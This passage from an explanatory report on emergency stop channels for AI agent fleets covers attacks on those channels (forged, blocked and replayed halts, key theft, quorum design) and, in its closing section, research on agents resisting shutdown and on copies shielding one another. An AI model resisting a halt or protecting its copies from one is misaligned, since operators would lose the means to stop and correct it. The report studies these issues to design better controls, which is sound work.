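If every copy restarts together, the fleet can bring down its own servers, as Service Control did in us-central1. AI agents may be especially prone to this. While a copy is working, the provider can keep the earlier part of its context partly processed, so each new step takes less computation. After a long halt, the servers have to process the whole context again.

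Suppose the million-copy fleet normally makes 100,000 requests a second, its servers can handle 150,000, and each copy's first request after the halt takes as much computing as 20 ordinary ones. If all the copies restart at once, their first requests amount to 20 million ordinary ones, which would occupy the servers for more than two minutes. If each harness gives up after 30 seconds and tries again, the servers will spend much of their time on requests that have already been abandoned, and the queue may never clear. If the copies instead restart evenly over half an hour, their first requests add the equivalent of only about 11,000 ordinary requests a second to the normal load, which keeps the total within the servers' capacity.

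Restarting in stages can also show the operator that the fault is still there. CrowdStrike's update crashed machines almost at once, so sending it to 1 per cent of customers and waiting an hour would have spared nearly everyone else. CrowdStrike had been sending that type of update to all customers together, and began releasing it in stages after the outage.

How much a stage reveals depends on how rare the fault is. If a fault strikes each copy with probability p in an hour, the chance that a stage of n copies shows it at least once in that hour is

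1 − (1 − p)^n

In a one-hour first stage of 10,000 copies, a fault that strikes one copy in 1,000 each hour will almost certainly appear, about ten times on average. A fault that strikes one in 100,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing, but would strike about ten copies an hour once the whole fleet was back. Extending the stage to 30 hours would raise the chance of seeing it to about 95 per cent. For rarer faults, no practical first stage is long enough, and the operator has to rely on simulations and on being able to stop the fleet again.

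Each stage needs its own test and somebody with the authority to refuse the next one. For the invoice agent, the company might go through four stages:

1. The agent can read the ledger and the bank's records but change nothing. Staff compare its list of unpaid invoices with their own.
2. It can match invoices to deliveries and mark them for approval, while people make the payments.
3. It can pay small invoices from a few familiar suppliers, and a person checks every payment the same day.
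4. It gets back its full permissions, with the daily limit on payments lower than before for the first few weeks.

The first stage matters most after a long halt. An invoice agent that stopped on 12 June and resumed on 1 July with its old context would work from a list of unpaid bills 19 days out of date. The company should either give it a fresh context built from the current ledger or make it check every saved item before acting. Starting fresh also removes any malicious instruction saved in the old context.

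## Attacks on the stop channel and how to protect it

The stop channel is the whole path from the person who orders a halt to the point where a copy stops. People who rely on a fleet can lose days of work in a mass halt, so anyone who gains control of the channel can do them serious harm. An attacker could forge a halt, block a genuine one, threaten a halt to extort money, or use the channel to send other commands. The channel is hard to protect because a measure that prevents one of these attacks can make another easier.

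### Forged halts

In March 2010 police in Austin, Texas, arrested a 20-year-old man who had lost his job at a car dealership. The dealership fitted the cars it sold with devices that could stop them from starting, which helped it repossess cars from buyers who fell behind on payments. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reports that police alleged he had used a former colleague's password to disable more than 100 cars and set off their horns. Some owners missed work and lost pay, and several had to call tow trucks.

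If the police were right, the man used a valid password, so the system accepted his orders and he didn't have to break any encryption. The dealership at first thought the cars had mechanical problems. The operator of an AI agent could similarly spend hours looking for a software fault, unless every stop leaves a record of who ordered it.

The emergency stop on Poland's railways is a radio signal that requires no password. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, said the system exists so that any train or post can stop all the trains within a small radius. In August 2023 people began sending the signal without authorization. The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* (2023) reports that the attack halted 20 trains. Officials cited in Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) said nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed in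 at least four regions.

Letting anyone stop a train makes sense, because a driver who sees an obstacle on the line has no time to ask for permission. But the weakness is hard to remove once a whole railway depends on the system. Poland had promised to upgrade by 2025, mostly to radios with encryption and authentication. In April 2025 the authorities caught a 57-year-old man in Wrocław who had been using the radio-stop signal to stop trains on the city's bridges for more than a year, according to *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* by ABW, Poland's internal security agency. ABW said he had risked a large-scale rail disaster. An AI developer that releases a harness with an unprotected stop command would have a similar problem, because the command would keep working on every copy whose owner hadn't installed the fix.

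### Blocked halts

An attacker who has taken over some copies of an agent will want to keep them running. The simplest way is to block the stop order, much as attackers tried to disable WannaCry's kill switch by flooding its domain with traffic.

Engineers who deliver software updates have studied this problem closely, because an attacker who knows of a flaw wants to keep machines from receiving the fix. The Update Framework, a specification for secure updates, acknowledges that someone who can intercept a machine's traffic can always cut it off, and requires only that the machine detect this. Uptane, a related standard for road vehicles, describes two subtler attacks. The attacker can slow the connection until almost nothing gets through, while it still appears to work at both ends. Or, in a freeze attack, the attacker can keep sending an old message with a genuine signature, so that the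 vehicle continues to treat it as current.

Leases defeat all of these attacks, but they let anyone who can cut the connection stop the fleet without forging anything. An operator therefore can't remove both dangers by choosing what a copy does when it loses contact.

Separate routes to the controller would make the connection harder to cut, and a longer lease would give staff more time to repair it. The operator also has to judge whether it would be worse for an agent to stop needlessly or to keep running when it should have stopped. An invoice agent with access to a bank account should probably stop when it loses contact, since late payments are less harmful than stolen ones. The clinic's agent might need a few more minutes to hand over its patients.

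### Threatening a halt

An attacker who can halt a fleet may be able to extort money by stopping a few hundred copies to prove that the threat is real, then demanding payment to leave the rest alone. There seems to be no documented case of anyone extorting money by threatening to halt a fleet of vehicles or AI agents, but the Texas dealership relied on the same leverage. It installed its devices because a driver whose car won't start has a strong reason to pay.

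A manufacturer or a government could have the same kind of leverage over a whole city. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo area, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old Dutch one from VDL. It ran the tests inside a mountain to isolate the buses from outside signals. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach the battery and power controls through the mobile network, and so could "in theory" stop the bus. The VDL bus couldn't receive software updates over the air.

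Yutong disputes this. It says that it sends updates only with the bus operator's approval and that they don't affect vehicle controls (Sustainable Bus, *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*). Movia, a Danish transport operator, told Fortune (2025) that advisers from the University of South-Eastern Norway had said neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. But driving a bus remotely takes far more access than stopping it, and Ruter also said that nobody could operate the buses remotely. Ruter didn't report any attempt to use the capability it found.

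Movia added that the advisers saw a problem with all vehicles with such electronics, whatever their origin. The potential leverage is large because the fleets are large. Yutong has about 110,000 buses in 130 countries and regions, according to RSIS (2026), although Ruter tested only one of those buses.

Ruter found it easy to isolate the Yutong bus because the bus had only one connection to its critical functions. Ruter also began delaying signals to the buses so that it could inspect updates before they arrived. A company that runs its own harness could likewise delay and inspect an AI provider's messages, but it could then hold back a genuine stop order too. Fast restarts and a fallback from another provider avoid this conflict, because an attacker who can stop an agent for only ten minutes has little to bargain with.

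### Sending other commands

Early on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe lost their connection to Viasat's KA-SAT network. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that an intruder reached the part of the network used to manage the modems, then sent legitimate management commands to many of them at once. The commands overwrote data the modems needed to connect.

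The attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. A factory reset could restore the modems, but Viasat often found it quicker to send new ones, and by the end of March it had shipped nearly 30,000. The attacker needed only ordinary management commands to disable the modems, and Viasat found no sign that the attacker had tampered with their software or used its normal process for updating them.

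If the stop channel also carried new instructions, tools or software, an attacker who controlled it could do more harm than by forging a halt. They could set a million copies of the agent to work for them. The copies would already hold their users' credentials, and they would look normal from outside because they would still be running. Researchers briefly had this kind of control over the Torpig botnet.

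The attack on KA-SAT hit only one consumer section of the network, and Viasat's government and mobility customers on the same satellite kept their service. This is evidence for dividing a fleet so that no single set of credentials can control all of it.

### Would a required kill switch create a new weakness?

These cases support an objection to the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu announced on 23 July in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) states the objection most strongly in its headline. The piece opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it, and argues that "good science fiction makes for bad policy."

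CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that a kill switch is a deliberate vulnerability that defenders then have to protect forever. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while guaranteeing the government access. The next year, researchers found a serious flaw that let unauthorised people exploit that access. As agents become part of banking, power grids and water systems, the piece argues, the switch would become a point of failure in all of them. It also predicts that foreign governments would avoid American agents that Washington could turn off.

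The piece acknowledges one limit to the comparison. The Clipper Chip threatened the confidentiality of messages, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. A victim can recover from many interruptions by restarting, but can't make a stolen message secret again. An interruption could still be serious if the service controls something like a water pump.

The main reply is that AI providers can already shut down their models. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June without any law requiring it to have a kill switch. An intruder with enough control over a provider's servers could presumably already do the same. The bill applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it. For these companies, stopping inference and ending users' access are ordinary operations.

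The reply is weaker where a law would add something that does not exist yet. If regulators read "shut down" as requiring providers to reach into customers' harnesses, providers would have to build new channels into thousands of companies' systems, and each channel could become a target. The U.S. Congress bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a halt, so an attacker could forge an order from the Secretary. The bill includes no rule on how a company should check that an order is genuine or secure the means of carrying it out. It does call for voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, which could cover both, and it tells the Secretary to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

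So the objection is weak against a duty to maintain controls that providers already use, but much stronger against new controls inside other companies' systems. A law could even reduce the danger by requiring providers to protect the controls they already have. CyberScoop's piece favours stronger security requirements instead of a kill switch, but Congress could require both.

### Comparing the losses

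Whether a stop channel is worth having depends on how much harm it prevents and how much it makes possible. It reduces the expected yearly loss when

e × s × D > f × C + h × H

where e is the number of emergencies a year that call for a fleet-wide halt, s is the chance that the halt works, and D is the damage a working halt would prevent. On the other side, f is the number of extra forged halts a year that the channel makes possible and C is the cost of one. The last two, h and H, are the frequency and cost of attacks that use the channel for other commands. Successful extortion would add a further cost.

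Nobody has measured any of these quantities. There have been too few emergencies to estimate e, and the June withdrawal came too soon after release for anyone to estimate C from it. The figure for f is especially easy to exaggerate. It should leave out attacks that an intruder could already carry out through the provider's servers.

Whether a stop channel is worth having depends partly on how much a forged halt would cost. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an emergency happens once in 20 years, a halt would prevent £2 billion of damage, and the halt works 99 per cent of the time. The channel then saves an average of £99 million a year. If a forged halt costs £500 million, and nobody can use the channel to send other commands, it is worth having as long as forged halts happen less than once every five years. If the fleet has become so important that a forged halt costs £5 billion,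 the limit is about one every 50 years.

The channel's design affects several of these quantities. Faster restarts reduce C, and better protection of the keys reduces f. H falls sharply if the channel can carry only a stop command.

### A key that can only stop

The person who orders a halt can sign it with a secret key, as the criminals behind GameOver Zeus did with their important commands. Each harness uses the matching public key to confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the order. The public key can't produce signatures, so the developer can safely include it in every copy of the harness.

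To protect the channel from an attack like the one on Viasat, the developer can write the harness so that someone who steals the signing key can use it only to forge a halt order. When the harness receives an order with a valid signature, it runs a stop routine already stored on the machine. The order can name the fleet or region it applies to, but it can't contain software, instructions for the agent or new settings.

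Attackers can also exploit a predictable stop routine. If a halt makes trading agents cancel their orders and place a standard hedge, someone who forges a halt knows in advance what many firms are about to buy. An operator could reduce this advantage by varying the routine's timing.

Updating the harness also requires a key, which is far more dangerous than the stop key because a thief could use it to remove the stop routine or add new commands. The Update Framework handles such differences in risk by dividing authority among roles, each with its own keys. The targets role approves the files that machines may install. The timestamp role signs frequent, short-lived statements about what is current, and the snapshot role lists which versions belong together. The root role, which does none of this daily work, decides which keys the other roles may use and can replace them after a theft.

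A fleet of agents could use a similar division:

| Key | What it can do | Where to keep it | Closest role in The Update Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Replace the other keys | Offline, in separate safes | Root |
| Update | Approve new harness software | Offline | Targets |
| Renewal | Extend leases by a few minutes | On a server | Timestamp |
| Stop | Stop copies | Offline, but close to its holder | None |
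| Restart | Let stopped copies run again | Offline | None |

The Update Framework describes the theft of a timestamp key as a minimal risk, because the thief can't approve any files with it. The theft of a renewal key would be more serious, since the thief could keep extending leases after the operator had stopped renewing them. A harness that has received a stop order should therefore ignore renewals until it receives a restart order. The thief could still extend the lease of any copy that the stop order doesn't reach.

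### Keeping keys offline

A key is offline if nobody can use it from the server it protects. Someone who breaks into the server therefore can't sign anything with it. The key might be kept in a special hardware device or, as Uptane's deployment guide suggests, on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. Signing with an offline key takes longer because a person has to fetch it.

A delay of a day hardly matters for a root key, which an operator may need once a year. But an operator may need a stop key at three in the morning, when a safe deposit box is inaccessible. A reasonable compromise is a small hardware device that each key holder carries and plugs in only to sign an order. A server has to sign renewals, since no person could sign them every minute.

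Uptane points out that adding more keys to the same server doesn't help, since an attacker who takes over the server can use all of them. The guide therefore allows a single key for each role that has to be online on the server that directs vehicles' updates.

If a key is stolen, the operator uses the root key to cancel it and name a replacement. Uptane recommends that car manufacturers also bring vehicles to a dealership, partly because a manufacturer can't be sure it can still securely update a compromised vehicle remotely. The equivalent for an agent would be for each customer to reinstall the harness from a clean copy. The Update Framework warns that safe recovery is nearly impossible if attackers obtain enough root keys to sign with.

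### Orders that nobody can replay

A valid signature doesn't prove that an order is recent. Suppose a company halts its agents in a drill in March, and an attacker records the signed order. If the order contains only the command "stop", the attacker can send it again in June and every harness will accept it.

To keep attackers from replaying old orders, each order needs a number, a date and an expiry time, all covered by the signature. The harness stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any order that has expired or whose number is not higher. The Update Framework uses version numbers and expiry dates in the same way to stop attackers from reinstalling old software with known flaws.

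Numbering the orders also creates a weakness. Someone who briefly controls the key could sign an order with the highest number the harness can store. The harness would then treat every later order as old and ignore a genuine halt. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover from it, machines discard the stored numbers for certain roles when the root role replaces those roles' keys, so the count can begin again.

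Expiry also means that a laptop switched off during a halt might connect a week later, after the stop order has expired, and resume work. The controller should keep issuing fresh stop orders until somebody authorises a restart, so that this doesn't happen. Expiry works only if the harness has the correct time, because an attacker who can turn back its clock can make an expired message look current. Uptane therefore requires a secure way for a vehicle's computers to get the time.

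The Drift theft shows the danger of approvals that do not expire. Drift is a cryptocurrency trading platform on the Solana network, and any two members of its five-person security council could authorise major changes. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* explains that attackers tricked two members into unknowingly signing approvals that transferred control of the platform. An ordinary Solana transaction expires after about 90 seconds, but these transactions relied on a feature that keeps an approval valid indefinitely. The attackers used the approvals weeks later and took $280 million, according to Fortune (2026). A short expiry would have forced them to deceive both members within the same minute or two.

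### How many people should have to agree

Requiring a quorum of at least k of n key holders to sign a halt order reduces the risk that one stolen key will stop a fleet. The best value of k depends on how often attackers obtain keys and how often key holders are unavailable.

Suppose there are five key holders. Each has a 2 per cent chance of losing control of their key to an attacker during a year, and a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable when an emergency occurs. Suppose also that all these events are independent. If any one holder can order a halt, an attacker needs one key, and the chance of getting at least one is

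1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6%

This example assumes that each of the five key holders has an independent 10 per cent chance of being unreachable. If any one of them can order a halt, the operator loses the ability to halt the fleet only when all five are unreachable, and the chance of that is 0.1^5, or 0.001 per cent. If all five must sign, an attacker needs every key to forge a halt and will almost never get them all. But then one unreachable holder prevents a genuine halt, and the chance that at least one is unreachable is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent.

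For the values in between, the chance of a forged halt is the sum of the chances of losing exactly k keys, exactly k + 1 keys, and so on up to five. For three of five, this is

10 × 0.02^3 × 0.98^2 + 5 × 0.02^4 × 0.98 + 0.02^5 = 0.008%

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders from five. The same formula, with 0.1 in place of 0.02, gives the chance that the quorum is unavailable, because the operator fails to get three signatures exactly when at least three holders are missing.

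| Signatures needed | Chance that an attacker can forge a halt in a year | Chance that a genuine halt is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | Almost zero | 41% |

Two or three signatures look best for a halt. Requiring a second signature makes a forged halt 25 times less likely and keeps a genuine halt available more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Uptane suggests stricter quorums for the keys that matter most, such as five of eight administrators for root keys and three of four for approving software. Those roles can tolerate a delay from a missing signature better than an emergency stop can.

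The choice of quorum can also determine whether a stop channel is worth having. In the earlier example, where a forged halt costs £5 billion, forged halts would cost an expected £480 million or so a year under the one-of-five rule, far more than the £99 million the channel saves. Under a three-of-five rule, they would cost less than £400,000 a year.

### When one failure exposes several keys

The figures for three of five are so good because the example assumes that keys are lost independently. In practice, key holders often work for the same company, use the same brand of hardware and trust the same colleagues. An attacker who can deceive one of them can try the same method on the rest, as Drift's attackers did.

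Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance each year of a single event that exposes all five keys, such as a flaw in the signing device. The chance of a forged halt under the three-of-five rule then rises roughly 130-fold, from 0.008 per cent to about 1 per cent. Adding a sixth or seventh holder with the same device would hardly reduce the risk.

Key holders can also become unreachable at the same time. If a power cut or a failed phone network has a 1 per cent chance of cutting off all five during an emergency, the one-of-five rule fails in about 1 per cent of emergencies instead of 0.001 per cent. An emergency involving a large fleet of agents might cause such a disruption, so the key holders should have a way to sign orders that doesn't depend on the fleet or on one company's network.

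Moving funds out of Ronin, a network used by players of an online game, required a quorum of five of nine signatures. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, controlled four of the nine keys, so the quorum was weaker than it looked. An attacker who obtained those four needed only one more. Ronin's *Community Alert* reports that in March 2022 an attacker took 173,600 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and $25.5 million in a digital currency tied to the dollar.

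The fifth key belonged to a separate organisation, Axie DAO, which had given Sky Mavis permission to use it the previous November. ITPro's *Cyber attackers' NFT blockchain heist nets hundreds of millions in stolen cryptocurrency* reports that some of the access remained after the arrangement ended. An intruder inside Sky Mavis could therefore reach all five signatures.

If an attacker has an independent 2 per cent chance of obtaining each of nine keys in a year, the probability of obtaining five or more is about 0.00004 per cent. If a single break-in at one company exposes five keys, and that break-in has a 2 per cent chance of happening, the probability is about 50,000 times as high. An operator should count how many separate break-ins an attacker would need, and recount whenever someone changes jobs or borrows access. For an AI fleet, the key holders could include people at the provider,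 a cloud company and an outside body, with different devices and no access to one another's systems.

### Limiting how much one order can stop

A developer can give each region or group of customers its own stop key, so that a stolen key affects only part of the fleet. But a fleet-wide halt then needs every region's order to succeed. Suppose a fleet has ten regions, each with its own five key holders and a three-of-five rule, and all the holders are independent. A forged halt of the whole fleet becomes practically impossible, and the chance of a forged halt in at least one region is about 0.08 per cent a year. However, the chance that at least one region can't order a genuine halt when it needs to is 8.2 per cent, compared with 0.86 per cent for a single group of key holders. An operator could add a fleet-wide key with a stricter quorum as a backup, although that would restore some of the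 original risk.

ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk* quotes a critic's warning that turning off very large numbers of Britain's smart electricity meters at once, through hacking or by mistake, could shock the grid and cause significant damage. The critic also said that a rogue programmer could write code to turn off every meter on a chosen date. The government asked GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to help design protections.

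Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures* limits how many critical commands an energy company can send in a given period. If the company hasn't set a limit for a type of critical command, the limit is zero. The network operator quarantines commands above the limit until the company investigates and sends a signed file listing which to release and which to delete. The operator then has up to 24 hours to act on the file. To request a higher limit, the company sends another signed file, with a higher sequence number than the last, and normally waits up to 72 hours for an answer. A fast-track request needs a justification and takes up to 24 hours.

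This would catch a forged mass disconnection, even one sent by an employee with a valid key, which a signature check alone would miss. It would also delay a genuine fleet-wide halt, possibly by a day or more. For AI agents, larger halt orders could instead require more signatures. One key holder might stop a single customer's copies, two a region, and three the whole fleet. Small emergencies, which are probably the most common, would then get the fastest response.

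### Restarting may need more signatures than stopping

A restart can require a larger quorum than a stop. The operator can reverse a forged halt after checking that nothing is wrong, but a forged restart during a real emergency sets a dangerous fleet running again, and the damage it does may be permanent. A restart can also usually wait for another signature, because people who are unreachable at night will probably answer by morning.

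An operator might therefore require two of five signatures to stop and four of five to restart. In the example, an attacker would have a 0.38 per cent chance of being able to forge a halt in a year, and a 0.00008 per cent chance for a restart. Four signatures would be unavailable 8.1 per cent of the time. Two signatures would be weak protection for a restart, because Drift's council also needed two of five and a single deception defeated it.

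The stricter rule helps someone who wants to cause an outage and makes extortion more attractive, since every hour spent looking for a fourth signature prolongs a forged halt. Restarting in stages reduces the problem. Two signatures could be enough to let the invoice agent read the ledger again, while restoring its permission to make payments would still require four.

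## When the agents themselves may resist

All the attackers considered so far were people, but an agent could also interfere with its own stop channel, even without a survival instinct. If the invoice agent's goal is to pay every supplier on time, being stopped would keep it from reaching that goal, so it has a reason to avoid being stopped. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Philosophers call self-preservation an instrumentally convergent goal because it helps achieve a wide range of other goals.

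*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out a gap in this argument. An agent that also cares about its users' wishes may lose more by resisting a stop than it gains by finishing its task. So the argument shows that an agent can have a reason to resist, but not that this reason will outweigh its reasons not to. Several mathematical models have been built to work out when it would.

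### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose only aim is to do what is best for a human, but which is uncertain how much a possible action is worth to that human. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

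To put invented numbers on this, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If the human always knows which case it is, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth

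0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e, the human's error rate, is below 1/3. Above that rate, the robot serves the human better by ignoring the switch.

The more confident a robot is, the fewer mistakes the human can make before waiting for their decision is worse than acting at once. If the robot gives the good outcome a probability of 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the human's error rate, so waiting is better only if the human errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it can judge what to do more reliably than the toddler can.

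Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't choose useful actions. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

Human error may be hard to keep low. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) notes that developers commonly train language models on people's choices between two answers, without letting them say they can't compare the two. Someone forced to choose may pick differently the next day and so appear irrational to the model, which then has less reason to defer to them.

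Emergency halts raise the same difficulty, because an operator who halts a fleet on weak evidence will often be wrong. An agent that reasoned like the robot might conclude that the operator is wrong too often to be worth obeying.

### Learning from being stopped

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid being stopped even if nobody gave it a reason to. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay inside, although its owner would rather it carried boxes in.

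Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, imposed from outside, and to use a learning method that doesn't hold the change against whatever the agent did before. One such method is Q-learning, which updates its estimates by the rule

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects after taking action a in situation s, r is the reward it has just received, and s′ is the situation it is now in. α sets how fast the estimate changes, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The "max" means the agent assumes it will take the best available action next, even if someone is about to force it to do something else. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so a forced stop lowers its estimate for the previous action. Orseau and Armstrong show how to modify Sarsa to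 avoid this.

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action. Early in training, the chance of interruption must also stay below 100% so the agent can still explore. A language model can learn about shutdown in ways the proof doesn't cover, such as by reading about it.

The guarantee for one learner doesn't extend to several. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car learns to follow closely, because then Adam never brakes and both cars arrive sooner. It learns this from the interruptions to Adam's car, without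 ever being interrupted itself.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that if agents can detect interruptions, they can exclude the affected observations from their learning. A developer that trains new models on records from a working fleet might similarly mark the steps affected by a halt. The developer would need to be careful about deleting those records, however, because removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce its own bias, as Orseau and Armstrong warn.

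### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard. They apply to any agent whose choices fit certain patterns, even if it has nothing like human desires.

According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. The theorem has six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, and prefers better odds of the outcomes it prefers. The agent must also care only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

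The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely be neutral about the button. Take an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. Suppose it is neutral between finding three facts in a short run and two in a long run. Because it prefers three facts to two in a long run, it must also prefer three in a long run to three in a short one. By the same reasoning, it can be neutral about at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long run. This assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes or count them as exactly equal.

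The third theorem concerns patience. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today may give up all 50 to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering the 101. A more patient agent is more useful for long projects, but it will also give up more to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed.

Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that people expect harm, and an agent that cares about their wishes may change its mind in response. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to. Thornley replies that developers can't currently confirm that the aversion to tampering an agent learns in training is general and strong enough to hold in every situation.

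They disagree mainly about how much future agents will care what people ask of them. Thorstad's argument is about orders that would avert a catastrophe. It seems weaker for precautionary halts, when an agent may have good reason to believe nothing is wrong.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes getting around the theorems by training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, however well or badly each run goes. The agents still prefer better results among runs of the same length. Resisting shutdown would usually waste such an agent's effort, because it would achieve more by putting that effort into its task, however long it ran. Researchers have trained simple agents this way in small grid worlds.

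Thorstad argues that this neutrality makes agents less useful. In one of his examples, an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend the game from two steps to five. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins. A neutral agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, even if the long one offers far more coins.

### Ranking obedience above everything else

Benavoli and colleagues keep the agent's preferences about shutdown but make them depend on the person's order, so that the agent prefers to stop when ordered to stop and to continue when ordered to continue. Without this condition, an agent with a strong preference for shutting down might try to cause its own shutdown.

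They argue that no ordinary number can express how much obeying matters. If obeying a stop is worth 1,000 points and the agent adds this to the value of its task, it will ignore the order whenever finishing the task is worth more than 1,000 points. A larger number only raises that threshold. They therefore compare options on obedience first and consider the task only when two options are equally obedient.

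This solves the problem in theory, provided that the agent has learned the ranking and recognises a genuine order. Benavoli and colleagues concede that such preferences are hard to learn from data. An agent that applies the ranking literally and is never fully certain of anything might also check for stop orders continually and never do its work, because the slightest increase in its chance of obeying the next order would outrank all of that work.

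*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also ranks an agent's aims in strict order. It shows that an agent can accept correction without benefiting people, or the reverse. Even a perfectly obedient fleet can therefore do harm until somebody notices and orders a halt.

### From one agent to ten thousand copies

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 copies, and each has a 0.001 probability of not complying with a stop order. If the copies fail independently, ten of them are expected to run on, and the chance that all of them stop is

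0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.005%

For a 99 per cent chance that every copy complies, each copy could have only about a one-in-a-million chance of failing.

But identical copies don't fail independently, as the experiments with paired agents showed. If compliance depends entirely on something they share, such as how the model interprets the wording of the order, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that all 10,000 stop and a 0.1 per cent chance that none do, even though the average number that fail to stop is still ten.

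Copies of an agent share a model but not a context, so their failures to stop are probably partly correlated. For example, 500 copies might be working against a deadline, and there might be a 2 per cent chance that the model ignores stop orders in that situation. On average ten copies would keep running, but either all 500 would or none would. An operator can track down ten stray copies and revoke their credentials one at a time, but hundreds or thousands require a stop that doesn't depend on the copies' compliance.

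If one shared factor decides whether copies obey a halt command, a drill that stops 10,000 of them is closer to one successful test than to 10,000. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a mass refusal is below 0.1 per cent, the operator would need about 3,000 successful drills that differed enough in wording, tasks and circumstances to count as independent.

### Would copies protect one another?

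Thornley's theorems concern a single agent, so they don't settle whether copies would protect one another. That depends partly on their goals. An agent whose goal is only to process its own batch of invoices has little reason to protect a copy working on another batch. But if its goal is for every supplier to be paid, any copy can serve that goal. It might then accept being stopped itself, because the others would carry on, yet resist a fleet-wide halt, which would end all their work. Tests that stop one copy at a time could miss that resistance.

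Thornley argues that exact copies a neutral agent makes of itself will also be neutral, and that making capable copies without this neutrality would be hard. But an agent can be neutral about its own shutdown and still care about another copy's. Given two runs of the same length, it might prefer the one in which other copies keep working, because more work gets done. Developers would presumably also have to train agents to be neutral about each other's shutdown.

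The off-switch game suggests a more hopeful answer, since an agent that defers to people because they may know better has the same reason to let them stop its copies. But copies with the same model and similar information will tend to judge people's reliability alike, so if one decides the operator is wrong, many others may too.

### What developers ask of their models

Some leading models have resisted shutdown in experiments with artificial settings, but Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to show how models would respond to a clear, well-explained order in a real emergency. Developers now write acceptance of shutdown into their rules. *THE Journal* reported in September 2026 that Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around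 the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but planned to have a revised version guide development from 2027.

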